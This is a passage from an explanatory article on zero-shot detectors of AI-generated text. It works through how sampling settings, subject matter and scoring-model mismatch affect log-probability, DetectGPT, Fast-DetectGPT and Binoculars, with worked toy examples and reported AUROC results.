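Sampling at a low temperature sharpens the model's probabilities in favor of likely words, but the detector scores the text with the original probabilities. In the toy vocabulary, a word drawn at a temperature of 1 has an average log-probability of −1.21, the negative of the entropy. The average rises to −1.02 at a temperature of 0.5 and to −0.83 at 0.1. The rise can be much larger with a real vocabulary, because low-temperature sampling avoids a long tail of improbable words.

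Su and colleagues measured how well each score separates human from model text as the sampling temperature changes. They had several models continue human news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories from the first 30 tokens, then scored the results with the model that had generated them. The figures are average AUROCs, calculated by treating high entropy as a sign of model text.

| Temperature | Log-probability | Rank | Log-rank | LRR | Entropy |
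|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.52 |

Log-probability is nearly perfect at a temperature of 0.5 and much weaker at 1. The entropy column also partly explains the disagreement over whether high or low entropy indicates a model. An AUROC of 0.26 means that the score ranks most pairs backwards, so treating low entropy as the sign of a model would give 0.74. GLTR's GPT-2 samples came from a temperature of 0.7 or from top-k sampling, where its hypothesis is more likely to hold, while Mitchell and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 1.

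With unadjusted sampling, the AUROC depends on how well the model predicts human writing. If the model predicted it perfectly, its samples would have the same distribution of scores as human text, and the AUROC would be 0.5. On Wikipedia paragraphs, Su and colleagues used log-probability and got 0.91 for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 0.43 for the stronger Llama-13B. Llama-13B's samples were on average slightly less probable than the human text.

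Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, found an even clearer reversal with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. They took 2,000 human texts of eleven kinds and generated counterparts under 37 sampling settings. The human texts averaged a perplexity of 14.3. The model's text averaged 4.1 at a temperature of 0.7, 11.1 at 0.9, 38.1 at 1.0 and 612 at 1.1. A repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words already used, raised perplexity to 108 even at its mildest setting. As with GPT-2 in the tests by Holtzman and colleagues, flagging low perplexity would tend to pick out the model's text at some settings and the human text at others.

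A threshold can still work in such cases if the person setting it knows which way the scores differ. Ippolito and colleagues labelled each passage by whether its likelihood was closer to the average for model text or for human text. This rule was 65% accurate on unadjusted samples and 61% accurate on top-k text. But it needs samples from the generator, made with the same settings, which is much of what zero-shot detection is supposed to avoid.

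Strobelt and Gehrmann expected that anyone who evaded GLTR by sampling unlikely words would get worse text. They were right at the extremes, since Dubois and colleagues describe the output at high temperatures as nonsensical. Ordinary settings are a more serious problem. With top-p sampling at *p* = 0.95, for example, the text is fluent, its vocabulary is about as varied as a person's, and its perplexity (19.1) is not far from the human figure.

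Sampling settings may affect chatbots less than the models in these experiments. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base models with versions that had undergone alignment tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Alignment tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. With so few plausible tokens, changing the temperature or top-p setting makes less difference. A chatbot's text should therefore be highly predictable under its own probabilities even without a low temperature, although it may be less predictable under a different model that a detector uses for scoring.

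### Why the subject can outweigh the author

Even with favourable sampling, predictability depends on what a text is about. Suppose a person writes a standard pancake recipe with a mean log-probability of −1.5, and a model writes a whimsical story with a mean of −2.8. A test that labels text scoring above −2.2 as machine-written gets both wrong, and no other threshold would get both right, because the human text has the higher score.

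Machine text can have high perplexity when the detector doesn't have the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysics" are unsurprising given that request, but the detector receives only the answer. Under their scoring model, the answer's perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text.

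A few words can be enough to cause this. In a 100-token passage, for example, five words might each have a probability of 0.9 with the prompt but only 0.00001 when the scoring model doesn't see it. Their log-probabilities would fall from −0.1 to −11.5, lowering the mean for the whole passage by 0.57. On the same scale, the perplexities that Dubois and colleagues report for human text and for model text at a temperature of 0.9 differ by only about 0.26. GLTR tends to colour the informative words red and purple, so when a person's prompt introduces an unusual topic, much of what looks human in the answer comes from the prompt.

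Human text can also look machine-generated. Models assign very high probabilities to passages that appear many times in their training data, such as famous quotations. Hans and colleagues designed their detector to correct for subject matter, and it still classified the US Constitution as machine-generated. Formulaic and formal writing is also predictable, so people who write that way are at greater risk of a false accusation.

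GLTR's validation results already showed signs of the problem. Gehrmann and colleagues fitted a small classifier to each feature using four of their six sources, tested it on the other two, and repeated this for the different combinations. The average-probability classifier had a mean AUROC of 0.71 with a spread of 0.25, so it worked well on some pairs of sources and badly on others. The rank-based classifier that Ippolito and colleagues later tried to reproduce was more consistent, with a mean of 0.87 and a spread of 0.07.

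One remedy is to compare a passage with other text on the same subject, most easily a slightly altered copy of the passage itself. The pancake recipe is still a pancake recipe after a few words are changed, so its predictable subject raises the log-probabilities of both versions by about the same amount, and subtracting one from the other largely cancels this effect. The difference then depends mainly on whether the original wording was more probable than the close alternatives. Mitchell and colleagues object that a threshold on average log-probability does not use this information, which their detector, DetectGPT, measures directly.

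## How does DetectGPT's perturbation test work?

DetectGPT compares a passage with slightly rewritten copies of itself. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize that text sampled from a language model sits near a local peak of that model's log-probability, so almost any small rewording lowers its log-probability. Human text should not sit near such a peak, so small rewordings should raise its log-probability about as often as they lower it.

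*Human Writer or AI?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), traces the idea to December 2022, when a fellow graduate student asked Eric Mitchell whether essays could be classified as ChatGPT's work. Mitchell suspected that even powerful models have small, arbitrary biases towards one phrasing of an idea over another. A model's own output follows these biases, which a rewrite from another source mostly doesn't share.

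The probability peak only has to be local. Text sampled at a temperature of 1 can be quite improbable overall, as Holtzman's perplexity figures showed, but still more probable than other ways of wording the same thing.

The toy vocabulary from earlier shows where the difference comes from. A word drawn from the model's own probabilities (0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08) has an average log-probability of −1.21. Suppose a second program replaces that word with one of the four, choosing each equally often. The replacement averages −1.59, so the rewrite lowers the average by 0.38. Now suppose the original word came from a person who also uses the four words equally often. The original and the replacement then have the same average, so the rewrite doesn't change it. Real people and rewriting programs choose words differently from each other, but neither follows the source model's probabilities, and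 the test relies on that.

The drop is not guaranteed. In the example, if the second program always picked "all", the most probable word, its rewrites would average −0.82 and score higher than the model's own text.

### From passage to score

The perturbation discrepancy of a passage *x* is

d(*x*) = log p(*x*) − mean of log p(*x̃*) over rewrites *x̃*

where p is the scoring model, ideally the same as the source model. The rewrites come from T5, a Google model that learned to fill gaps in text. The procedure has five steps:

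1. Hide randomly chosen two-word spans until about 15% of the words are missing. A 200-word passage loses 15 spans, or 30 words.
2. Have T5 fill all the gaps, sampling at a temperature of 1.
3. Repeat with new random gaps until there are enough rewrites, usually 100.
4. Compute the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite under the scoring model.
5. Subtract the rewrites' mean from the original's value, divide by the standard deviation of the rewrites' values, and flag the passage if the result is above a threshold.

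The code that Mitchell and colleagues published keeps at least one visible word between gaps, so that T5 always has some local context. It also uses the average log-probability per token instead of the total, because T5 can change the passage's length by filling a two-word gap with one word or four.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts different passages on a common scale. In some texts, changing 30 words barely moves the average, while in others the average varies widely from one rewrite to the next. A drop of 0.1 means more in the first kind of text.

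The test doesn't require a classifier, but Mitchell and colleagues did use data to choose the span length. They tried spans of two, five and ten words on news articles they had set aside, found that two worked best, and used that length in every other experiment.

### A story and a recipe

The pancake recipe and the whimsical story defeated a threshold on average log-probability, because the person's recipe was more predictable (−1.5) than the model's story (−2.8). Here are the same two texts with five invented rewrites each, scored by the model that wrote the story:

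| | Story (written by the model) | Recipe (written by a person) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.80 | −1.50 |
| Rewrite 1 | −2.95 | −1.46 |
| Rewrite 2 | −2.88 | −1.58 |
| Rewrite 3 | −3.00 | −1.49 |
| Rewrite 4 | −2.92 | −1.55 |
| Rewrite 5 | −2.90 | −1.47 |
| Mean of rewrites | −2.93 | −1.51 |
| Discrepancy | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of rewrites | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Discrepancy ÷ standard deviation | 3.1 | 0.2 |

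All five rewrites of the story are less probable than the original. Three rewrites of the recipe are more probable than the original and two are less probable, so the differences nearly cancel. Any threshold between 0.2 and 3.1 now classifies both texts correctly, even though recipes are more predictable than whimsical stories.

A discrepancy of 0.13 is an average per token. Over 200 tokens it adds up to 26, which means the original wording is about 200 billion times as probable as a typical rewrite.

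The example also suggests why the test needs so many rewrites. A single rewrite of the recipe could score −1.58, giving a discrepancy of 0.08, or −1.46, giving −0.04. The random error in the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of rewrites, so averaging 100 rewrites cuts the error to a tenth of that from a single rewrite. Mitchell and colleagues tested different numbers of rewrites on 100 examples from each of three collections and found that accuracy improved up to about 100 rewrites, then levelled off.

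### The link to curvature

DetectGPT describes its method in the subtitle as using "probability curvature", and it mathematically relates the discrepancy to a standard measure of how sharply a function bends.

For now, we can treat *x* as if it were a point in a continuous space, so that f(*x*) = log p(*x*) has derivatives. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of f's second derivatives at *x*. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the curvature along every axis. Near a peak, f bends downward in all directions, so the trace is negative.

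Computing a Hessian for a large model is impractical, but one can estimate its trace with random vectors. If the entries of a vector *z* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

tr(H) = E[*z*ᵀH*z*]

where E stands for the average over many draws of *z*. This is Hutchinson's trace estimator. The proof, which *PyHessian* (2019) gives in one line, uses the fact that the average of *zz*ᵀ is the identity matrix. It follows that tr(H) = tr(H E[*zz*ᵀ]) = E[tr(H*zz*ᵀ)] = E[*z*ᵀH*z*].

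The quantity *z*ᵀH*z* is the second derivative of f in the direction *z*, and one can approximate it from three values of f, without computing H at all. Take a step of size *h* forward and another backward:

*z*ᵀH*z* ≈ [f(*x* + *hz*) + f(*x* − *hz*) − 2f(*x*)] / *h*²

Setting *h* to 1, averaging over *z* and reversing the sign gives

−tr(H) ≈ 2f(*x*) − E[f(*x* + *z*) + f(*x* − *z*)]

If the noise is symmetric, meaning that *z* and −*z* are equally likely, forward and backward steps have the same average. The two terms merge, and dividing by two leaves

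−tr(H) / 2 ≈ f(*x*) − E[f(*x* + *z*)]

The right-hand side has the same form as the perturbation discrepancy, but with random steps instead of T5's rewrites. A large positive discrepancy therefore corresponds to strongly negative curvature, as found near a peak.

We can check this with a function of two variables, f(*a*, *b*) = −*a*² − 3*b*² + 2*ab*, which has a peak value of 0 at (0, 0). The second derivatives on the diagonal are −2 and −6, so the trace is −8. Let each entry of *z* be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The four possible steps from the peak give values of −2, −6, −6 and −2. Their average is −4, so the average drop is 4, half the size of the trace. This match is exact because f is quadratic, but it is an approximation for other functions.

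### Where the derivation is loose

Text is discrete, so there is no derivative between "dog" and "cat". Mitchell and colleagues therefore treat T5 as if it first moves a short distance in a space of meanings and then converts the result into words. Under this interpretation, the discrepancy measures curvature along the surface of natural-sounding text rather than across all possible strings of tokens. The interpretation alone is not enough to justify the derivation.

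Symmetry is probably the weakest assumption. Replacing "dog" with "cat" has no opposite, so we can't say that T5 makes the reverse change equally often. T5 also produces some wordings more often than others, and its rewrites will tend to drift towards them. That breaks the requirement that the noise average to zero, which *Hutch++* (2020), a paper on trace estimation, includes among the conditions for Hutchinson's method. If the noise doesn't average to zero, the slope of the function also affects the result. On a hillside with no curvature, steps that mostly lead downhill still produce a drop. A positive discrepancy could therefore mean that the passage is near a peak, or just that T5 tends to substitute words to which the scoring model assigns lower probability.

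The step size is another difficulty, because finite differences are accurate only over distances where the function is roughly quadratic. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses a similar method on the loss functions of neural networks, keeps steps within 0.05 of the starting point, and warns that the user must choose a suitable range. DetectGPT sets *h* to 1, and there is no obvious way to measure how far a passage has moved when 30 of its 200 words change.

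The rewrites also have to stay natural. Swapping in random words would lower the log-probability of almost any passage so much that the difference between human and model text would disappear. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on 200 Wikipedia passages, with GPT-2 models of several sizes as the source. Random replacement did poorly, and larger versions of T5 gave better detection than smaller ones. They argue that this supports the curvature interpretation because a larger T5 represents meaning better. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that a small T5 produces clumsy rewrites that any model would score low.

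*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes the same score without mentioning curvature. It classes the score as an approximate likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text is under the suspected model with how probable one would expect it to be in general. DetectGPT estimates the second probability from the rewrites. This interpretation doesn't require symmetric noise or small steps, and it matches the toy example, where the signal came from a difference between two sets of word preferences. The plotting code from Mitchell and colleagues also labels the difference "log likelihood ratio". The curvature derivation is best read as a motivation for the test, whose value depends on how well it separates human-written from AI-generated passages in practice.

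### Results when the source model is available

The main experiment used five open models, from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Mitchell and colleagues gave each model the first 30 tokens of a human text and had it continue at a temperature of 1. The human texts were news articles from XSum, Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, and stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts, from WritingPrompts. Each model then scored its own output and the human originals, so every detector had white-box access.

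The table gives AUROCs, first averaged over the five source models and then for GPT-NeoX alone.

| Score | News, average | Wikipedia, average | Stories, average | News, NeoX | Wikipedia, NeoX | Stories, NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
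| Entropy (high = model) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| DetectGPT | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

DetectGPT's improvement is large on news. A random human article scores higher than a random model article 13% of the time with log-rank, the best of the older scores, and 3% of the time with DetectGPT. On stories, the older scores left little room for improvement. DetectGPT did best in fourteen of the fifteen combinations of model and collection. The exception was GPT-NeoX on stories, where log-rank was slightly better.

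In the Wikipedia column, however, DetectGPT's AUROC falls as the models get larger, from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.97 for two models of 2.7 billion parameters, 0.90 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 0.79 for GPT-NeoX. Su and colleagues' Wikipedia results with plain log-probability show the same pattern. The cause may again be that stronger models predict human prose better, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The decline is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' remark that models which imitate human writing imperfectly "essentially watermark themselves implicitly".

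Top-p and top-k sampling made detection a little easier. With *p* = 0.96, DetectGPT averaged 0.98 on news, 0.94 on Wikipedia and 0.98 on stories. Log-rank improved more, to 0.93, 0.92 and 0.98, which halved DetectGPT's lead on news and eliminated it on stories. Mitchell and colleagues had chosen the setting in which simple scores do worst. That is fair for a hard test, but DetectGPT's advantage over log-rank will be smaller wherever the generating program excludes the least likely tokens.

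Stanford HAI reported that DetectGPT identifies authorship correctly 95% of the time, but the 0.95 figure is an AUROC, which is the share of human-model text pairs in which the model text gets the higher score. If human and model scores formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 would correspond to about 88% accuracy at the best threshold, and a threshold that flags 1% of human texts would catch only half of the model texts. The real curves may have a different shape, and each test used at most 500 human passages, which is too few to check the shape.

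The perturbations were meant to correct for differences in subject matter, and the evidence that they do is good but narrow. Mitchell and colleagues plotted the discrepancies of human and GPT-Neo texts from four collections, and a single threshold slightly below 0.1 separated the two in all of them. A user would therefore not need to know a passage's genre beforehand. However, the plots cover only the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, so they don't show whether the same threshold suits other source models.

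Passage length had no consistent effect on detection. When the researchers split the passages into three groups by length, the pattern varied with the collection and the model. They suspect that very long passages can make detection worse, because T5 has to fill dozens of gaps at once and may mix them up. Filling a few gaps at a time might help.

### Edited text and other scoring models

People often edit a language model's output before they submit it. Mitchell and colleagues simulated this by replacing five-word spans in the generated news articles with text from T5 until a chosen share of each article was new. DetectGPT's AUROC fell gradually but was still above 0.8 when nearly a quarter of the text had been replaced, and it beat the other scores at every level of revision. The other scores also fell, except entropy, which was the weakest on average and improved slightly up to 24% replacement.

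T5 is a poor substitute for a human editor because it fills each gap to fit the surrounding words, while a student might reorder an argument, cut a paragraph or add an example from class. Mitchell gave Stanford HAI a more cautious figure, saying that detection remained fairly good when fewer than 10% to 15% of the words had changed. By then, a week after the demo went online, feedback had also shown that users could sometimes evade detection by asking ChatGPT to write in an idiosyncratic way.

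All the results so far use the source model as the scoring model. Mitchell and colleagues also tested all nine pairings of source and scorer among GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, using 200 samples from each of the three collections. Detection was best when a model scored its own text. The toy example suggests this is because the drop after rewriting comes from word preferences particular to the source model, and another model shares only some of them.

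The choice of substitute scoring model also mattered. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scorers on average than GPT-J, the largest of the three, so the largest available model isn't necessarily the best choice. The researchers suggested combining several scoring models. The experiment tested only three models, all from before ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about which properties make a good scorer.

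### Comparison with OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors

Mitchell and colleagues also ran the two RoBERTa detectors that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 text. These detectors matched or outperformed DetectGPT on English news but did much worse on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered by human experts. They failed altogether on German news, while DetectGPT's results hardly changed between English and German.

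This test changed the source model as well as the topic or language, so its results don't show the effect of topic or language alone. According to the scripts that Mitchell and colleagues released, GPT-2 wrote the XSum articles, a multilingual model called mGPT wrote a second set of English articles and the German ones, and PubMedGPT, a model specialised in biomedical text, wrote the medical answers. OpenAI had built its detectors for GPT-2's output, so the medical answers tested them on a new subject and a new source model at once. The medical answers could also be shorter, with a minimum of 30 words against 55 elsewhere, and OpenAI had found in its own tests that its detector was less accurate on short passages.

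DetectGPT, by contrast, had the exact source model for every collection and a multilingual version of T5 to rewrite the German text, both large advantages. The comparison shows that a GPT-2 detector can fail badly outside its training data and that a perturbation test keeps working if it has the source model's probabilities. It doesn't show how well a RoBERTa classifier trained on PubMedGPT's answers would have done. Fairer tests against retrained classifiers came later.

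The researchers then tested the detectors on two of the largest models available at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 Jumbo, each with 175 billion parameters. Neither company's interface returned the full list of candidate tokens, so the researchers couldn't use the rank and entropy tests. Both interfaces did return the log-probability of each token in the text, which is all DetectGPT needs from them. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

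| Text and source model | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | Log-probability | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers, GPT-3 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Medical answers, Jurassic-2 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| News, GPT-3 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| News, Jurassic-2 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Stories, GPT-3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Stories, Jurassic-2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
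| Average | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

DetectGPT averages one point higher than RoBERTa-large, but its lead comes entirely from the medical answers. On news and stories alone, RoBERTa-large averages 0.90 and DetectGPT 0.85. RoBERTa-large was trained only on GPT-2's writing, so its performance on text from models a hundred times larger is impressive and somewhat weakens the claim that trained detectors don't work on a new source model.

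The samples were small, with 150 examples per cell and 200 per collection in the earlier comparison. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.84 from 150 human and 150 model texts has a margin of error of about ±0.045. The gap on medical answers is too large to be due to chance, but the one-point difference between the averages is not meaningful.

Mitchell declined to compare DetectGPT with the classifier that OpenAI released in early 2023, saying that there was no standard dataset on which to run both. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI reported that the classifier caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text.

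### Cost and access

A plain log-probability score takes one pass of the scoring model over the text. DetectGPT with 100 rewrites takes 101 passes, and T5 also has to generate the rewrites. For a 200-token text, the scoring model processes about 20,000 tokens. Screening 10,000 essays of that length would take roughly a million passes.

Scoring the rewrites is slow on one's own computer, but commercial models also charge by the token. The GPT-3 experiments used 75 rewrites per passage, and according to a comment in the DetectGPT code, OpenAI counted each scored token twice, so checking a single 200-token passage meant paying for about 30,000 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues cut the sample to 150 passages because of the cost. *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model* (2023) reduces this expense by fitting a second model that takes little compute and predicts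 the log-probabilities of rewrites, so the detector doesn't have to query the source model for each one.

Other methods do not rewrite the passage. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) examines alternatives at each token, which removes the repeated scoring. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes how much of the preceding text the scoring model receives.

Even when scoring takes less compute, DetectGPT works best with white-box access, meaning access to the probabilities the model assigns to text. ChatGPT didn't offer this when Mitchell and colleagues published their paper, so they couldn't test DetectGPT directly on the system that had prompted the idea. A teacher with a suspicious essay usually doesn't know which model might have written it, and has to score it with a substitute model.

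## Can a zero-shot test work when the source model is unknown?

When the source model is unknown or returns only text, detectors usually score the passage with an open model. A commercial model's interface may give the probabilities of tokens the model has just generated, but it rarely gives those the model would assign to an essay written elsewhere. With an open model, how well the test works depends on how closely that model's token probabilities resemble those of the source model.

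DetectGPT lost a lot of accuracy when the scoring model was not the source model. *Fast-DetectGPT* reports tests in which GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored text from every source. On text from four other open models, DetectGPT's mean AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.95 when each model scored its own output. It was 0.82 on ChatGPT's text and 0.62 on GPT-4's. A plain average of GPT-Neo's log-probabilities, with no rewriting, reached 0.94 on ChatGPT's text and 0.82 on GPT-4's, so DetectGPT's rewriting step lowered accuracy on both.

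### Why a mismatch hurts

Suppose three words could come next. The source model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the scoring model gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A word drawn from the source model then has an average log-probability of −1.11 under the scoring model, while a word drawn from the scoring model averages −0.90. The difference of 0.21 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. This mismatch lowers the scores of the source model's text, so a person whose word preferences are closer to the scoring model's can easily score higher.

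Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *DivScore*, derive a general version of this for detectors that score text by its likelihood. They conclude that the AUROC rises with

KL(human ‖ source) − KL(scoring model ‖ source)

The test therefore works only if human writing is further from the source model than the scoring model is. Human writing gets closer to the source as source models get better at imitating it, and the scoring model gets further away when it was trained on little text of the kind being tested, as may be the case for a small general-purpose model scoring legal or medical prose.

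### Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT needs a fresh pass for each rewrite because changing one word changes the context of every word after it. Fast-DetectGPT keeps the passage as written and, at each position, considers which other tokens a model could have put there given the preceding words. A language model computes the probabilities of all these alternatives in a single pass over the text, so comparing them with the actual token takes very little computation.

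The score is

(log p(*x*) − μ) / σ

where log p(*x*) is the log-probability of the passage, μ is the expected log-probability if a model had chosen the token at each position, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity. The choices at different positions are independent once the original text is fixed, so μ is the sum of the expected values at each position and σ² is the sum of the variances. The detector can calculate both exactly, without drawing any samples.

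Take a single position, after the words "The soup needs more", and suppose only three words are possible:

| Next word | Probability | Log-probability | Difference from expected value | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.6 | −0.51 | +0.39 | +0.7 |
| pepper | 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.31 | −0.5 |
| thyme | 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.40 | −2.5 |

The expected log-probability is 0.6 × (−0.51) + 0.3 × (−1.20) + 0.1 × (−2.30), or about −0.90, and the standard deviation is 0.56. The most likely word has a log-probability a little above the expected value, and the least likely word has one far below it.

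One position is weak evidence, but small preferences add up. If every position in a 200-token passage has the same three probabilities, and the writer picks the most likely word 70% of the time, the second 25% and the third 5%, the log-probability exceeds its expected value by an average of 0.124 per token, or 24.8 in total. The standard deviation of the total is 0.56 × √200, or 7.9, so the score is 3.1. With the same habits, a 50-token passage would score only 1.6, which is one reason longer texts are easier to classify.

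*Fast-DetectGPT* reports that model text typically scores around 3 and human text around 0. Human text should score near 0 if the scoring model predicts human writing well, because the text will then be about as improbable, on average, as the model's probabilities imply. But a writer who picked the three words in exactly the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would also average 0, so a clearly positive score means that the source chose likely words more often than those probabilities imply. Low temperatures, truncated sampling and alignment tuning all have this effect, and the ChatGPT and GPT-4 passages in these tests were generated at a temperature of 0.8. This may be why the test handles an unknown source better. The scoring model's probabilities don't have to match the source's exactly if the source favours words that both models rank highly strongly enough.

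The detector can use one model to supply the alternatives and another to score them. The usual pair for an unknown source is GPT-J for the alternatives and GPT-Neo for the scores. If one model does both, −μ is the entropy of its predictions, and the numerator is the log-probability plus the entropy, two quantities that GLTR already computed. The entropy provides the baseline that a threshold on log-probability alone lacks.

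Fast-DetectGPT was about 340 times faster than DetectGPT on news articles from five open models, taking 233 seconds instead of 79,113 (about 22 hours) on the same type of graphics processor. It was also more accurate. Using GPT-J and GPT-Neo in place of the source model, it had an AUROC of 0.96 on ChatGPT's text and 0.91 on GPT-4's. On ChatGPT's stories, its TPR was 87% at 1% FPR, although that threshold depends on only one or two of the 150 human stories.

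### Binoculars

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, also compares a text's observed predictability with an expected value, but it divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. It uses two related open models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, the second of which has had further training to follow instructions. The score is perplexity divided by cross-perplexity, with both on a logarithmic scale:

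score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability of the actual tokens under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The log-cross-perplexity is the expected value of that average if Falcon-7B had chosen the token at each position. This works only if the two models split text into the same tokens. A low score suggests that a model wrote the text, unlike with the scores discussed so far.

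In the soup example, suppose Falcon-7B-Instruct gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected value in the denominator is 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 2.30, or 1.08. A writer who chooses words in the base model's proportions has a log-perplexity of 1.08 and a score of 1. A writer who follows Falcon-7B-Instruct's proportions has a log-perplexity of 0.90 and a score of 0.83. The probabilities are invented, but the scores are close to real ones. Hans and colleagues report that human text averages about 1, and they set their threshold at 0.901.

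The example also suggests why one model should be a base model and the other instruction-tuned. A base model learns mostly from human writing, while an instruction-tuned model is closer to a chatbot, so the ratio compares a text with both. Consistent with this, Binoculars' accuracy rose almost steadily as Hans and colleagues trained the second model on more instruction data. Binoculars still worked fairly well with Falcon-7B in both roles.

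Dividing log-perplexity by its expected value largely solves the capybara problem. GPT-4's paragraph about the capybara astrophysicist had a high log-perplexity of 2.20, but the two Falcon models made uncertain predictions throughout such a strange passage, so the expected value was about 3.0. The resulting score of 0.73 was well inside the machine range, whereas DetectGPT classified the paragraph as human. Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" had a log-perplexity of only 1.12, probably because the lyrics are all over the internet, but its expected value was 1.22, and its score of 0.92 was just inside the human range. A threshold on perplexity alone could not classify both correctly, because the human text had the lower perplexity. The same correction should help some people who write predictable, formal prose.

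The correction is incomplete, because "capybara" is still surprising when it first appears. The correction helps only afterwards, when the word is part of the context and affects both the observed and the expected values. Still, changes in style had little effect in practice. When Hans and colleagues told a Llama 2 chatbot to write like a pirate, the share of its text that Binoculars caught fell by only one percentage point.

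In the original results, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, Binoculars detected 95% of ChatGPT's news articles, 93% of its stories and 98% of its student essays. Perplexity alone detected 65%, 86% and 78%. However, the news collection contained 2,500 human articles, and 0.01% of that is a quarter of one article. In effect, these figures are detection rates at a threshold that none of the human texts crossed. They are also for an earlier generation of models, and already in March 2024 Binoculars missed 58% of GPT-4's samples in a small test by the same researchers.

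### Results on later commercial models

*kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared zero-shot detectors on text from eight commercial models, the newest from early 2025. It used 900 human texts and 3,600 model texts, drawn from news, stories, scientific abstracts and medical answers. Every detector had to score the text with open models. The table gives AUROCs.

| Source model | Log-probability | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
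|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.907 | 0.783 | 0.949 | 0.994 |
| GPT-4 | 0.769 | 0.614 | 0.900 | 0.981 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.676 | 0.455 | 0.854 | 0.966 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.866 | 0.797 | 0.926 | 0.981 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.903 | 0.778 | 0.947 | 0.986 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.762 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.971 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.807 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.839 | 0.594 | 0.955 | 0.990 |
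| **Mean** | 0.808 | 0.663 | 0.893 | 0.974 |

DetectGPT did worse than plain log-probability on all eight models. Binoculars did best on all eight, and its lead over Fast-DetectGPT was largest on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So zero-shot detection with an unrelated scoring model can rank texts very well, at least when nobody has edited them.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formulas, because each detector ran with its usual scoring models, which strongly affect the results. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested Fast-DetectGPT with several open models on text from five commercial ones. The average AUROC was 0.91 with GPT-J and GPT-Neo, but only 0.79 with Llama 3 8B, 0.75 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 with Phi-2. The last three are newer and generally more capable, but each was used alone, so part of the difference may come from using one model instead of a pair. *AdaDetectGPT*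 (2025) found a similar gap for Wikipedia paragraphs written by OPT, an open model from Meta. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.82 with the GPT-J and GPT-Neo pair and 0.65 with a different choice. There is still no dependable rule for choosing a scoring model in advance.

A scoring model that suits one source can also fail on another, even when the human texts stay the same. On one collection of legal documents, Chen and colleagues found that Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.98 for text from DeepSeek-V3, 0.57 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.38 for GPT-4o. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.98 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.46 for GPT-4o. The subject was the same throughout, so the source models must have written legal prose in different ways, and the scoring models matched only some of them.

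### Scores below chance

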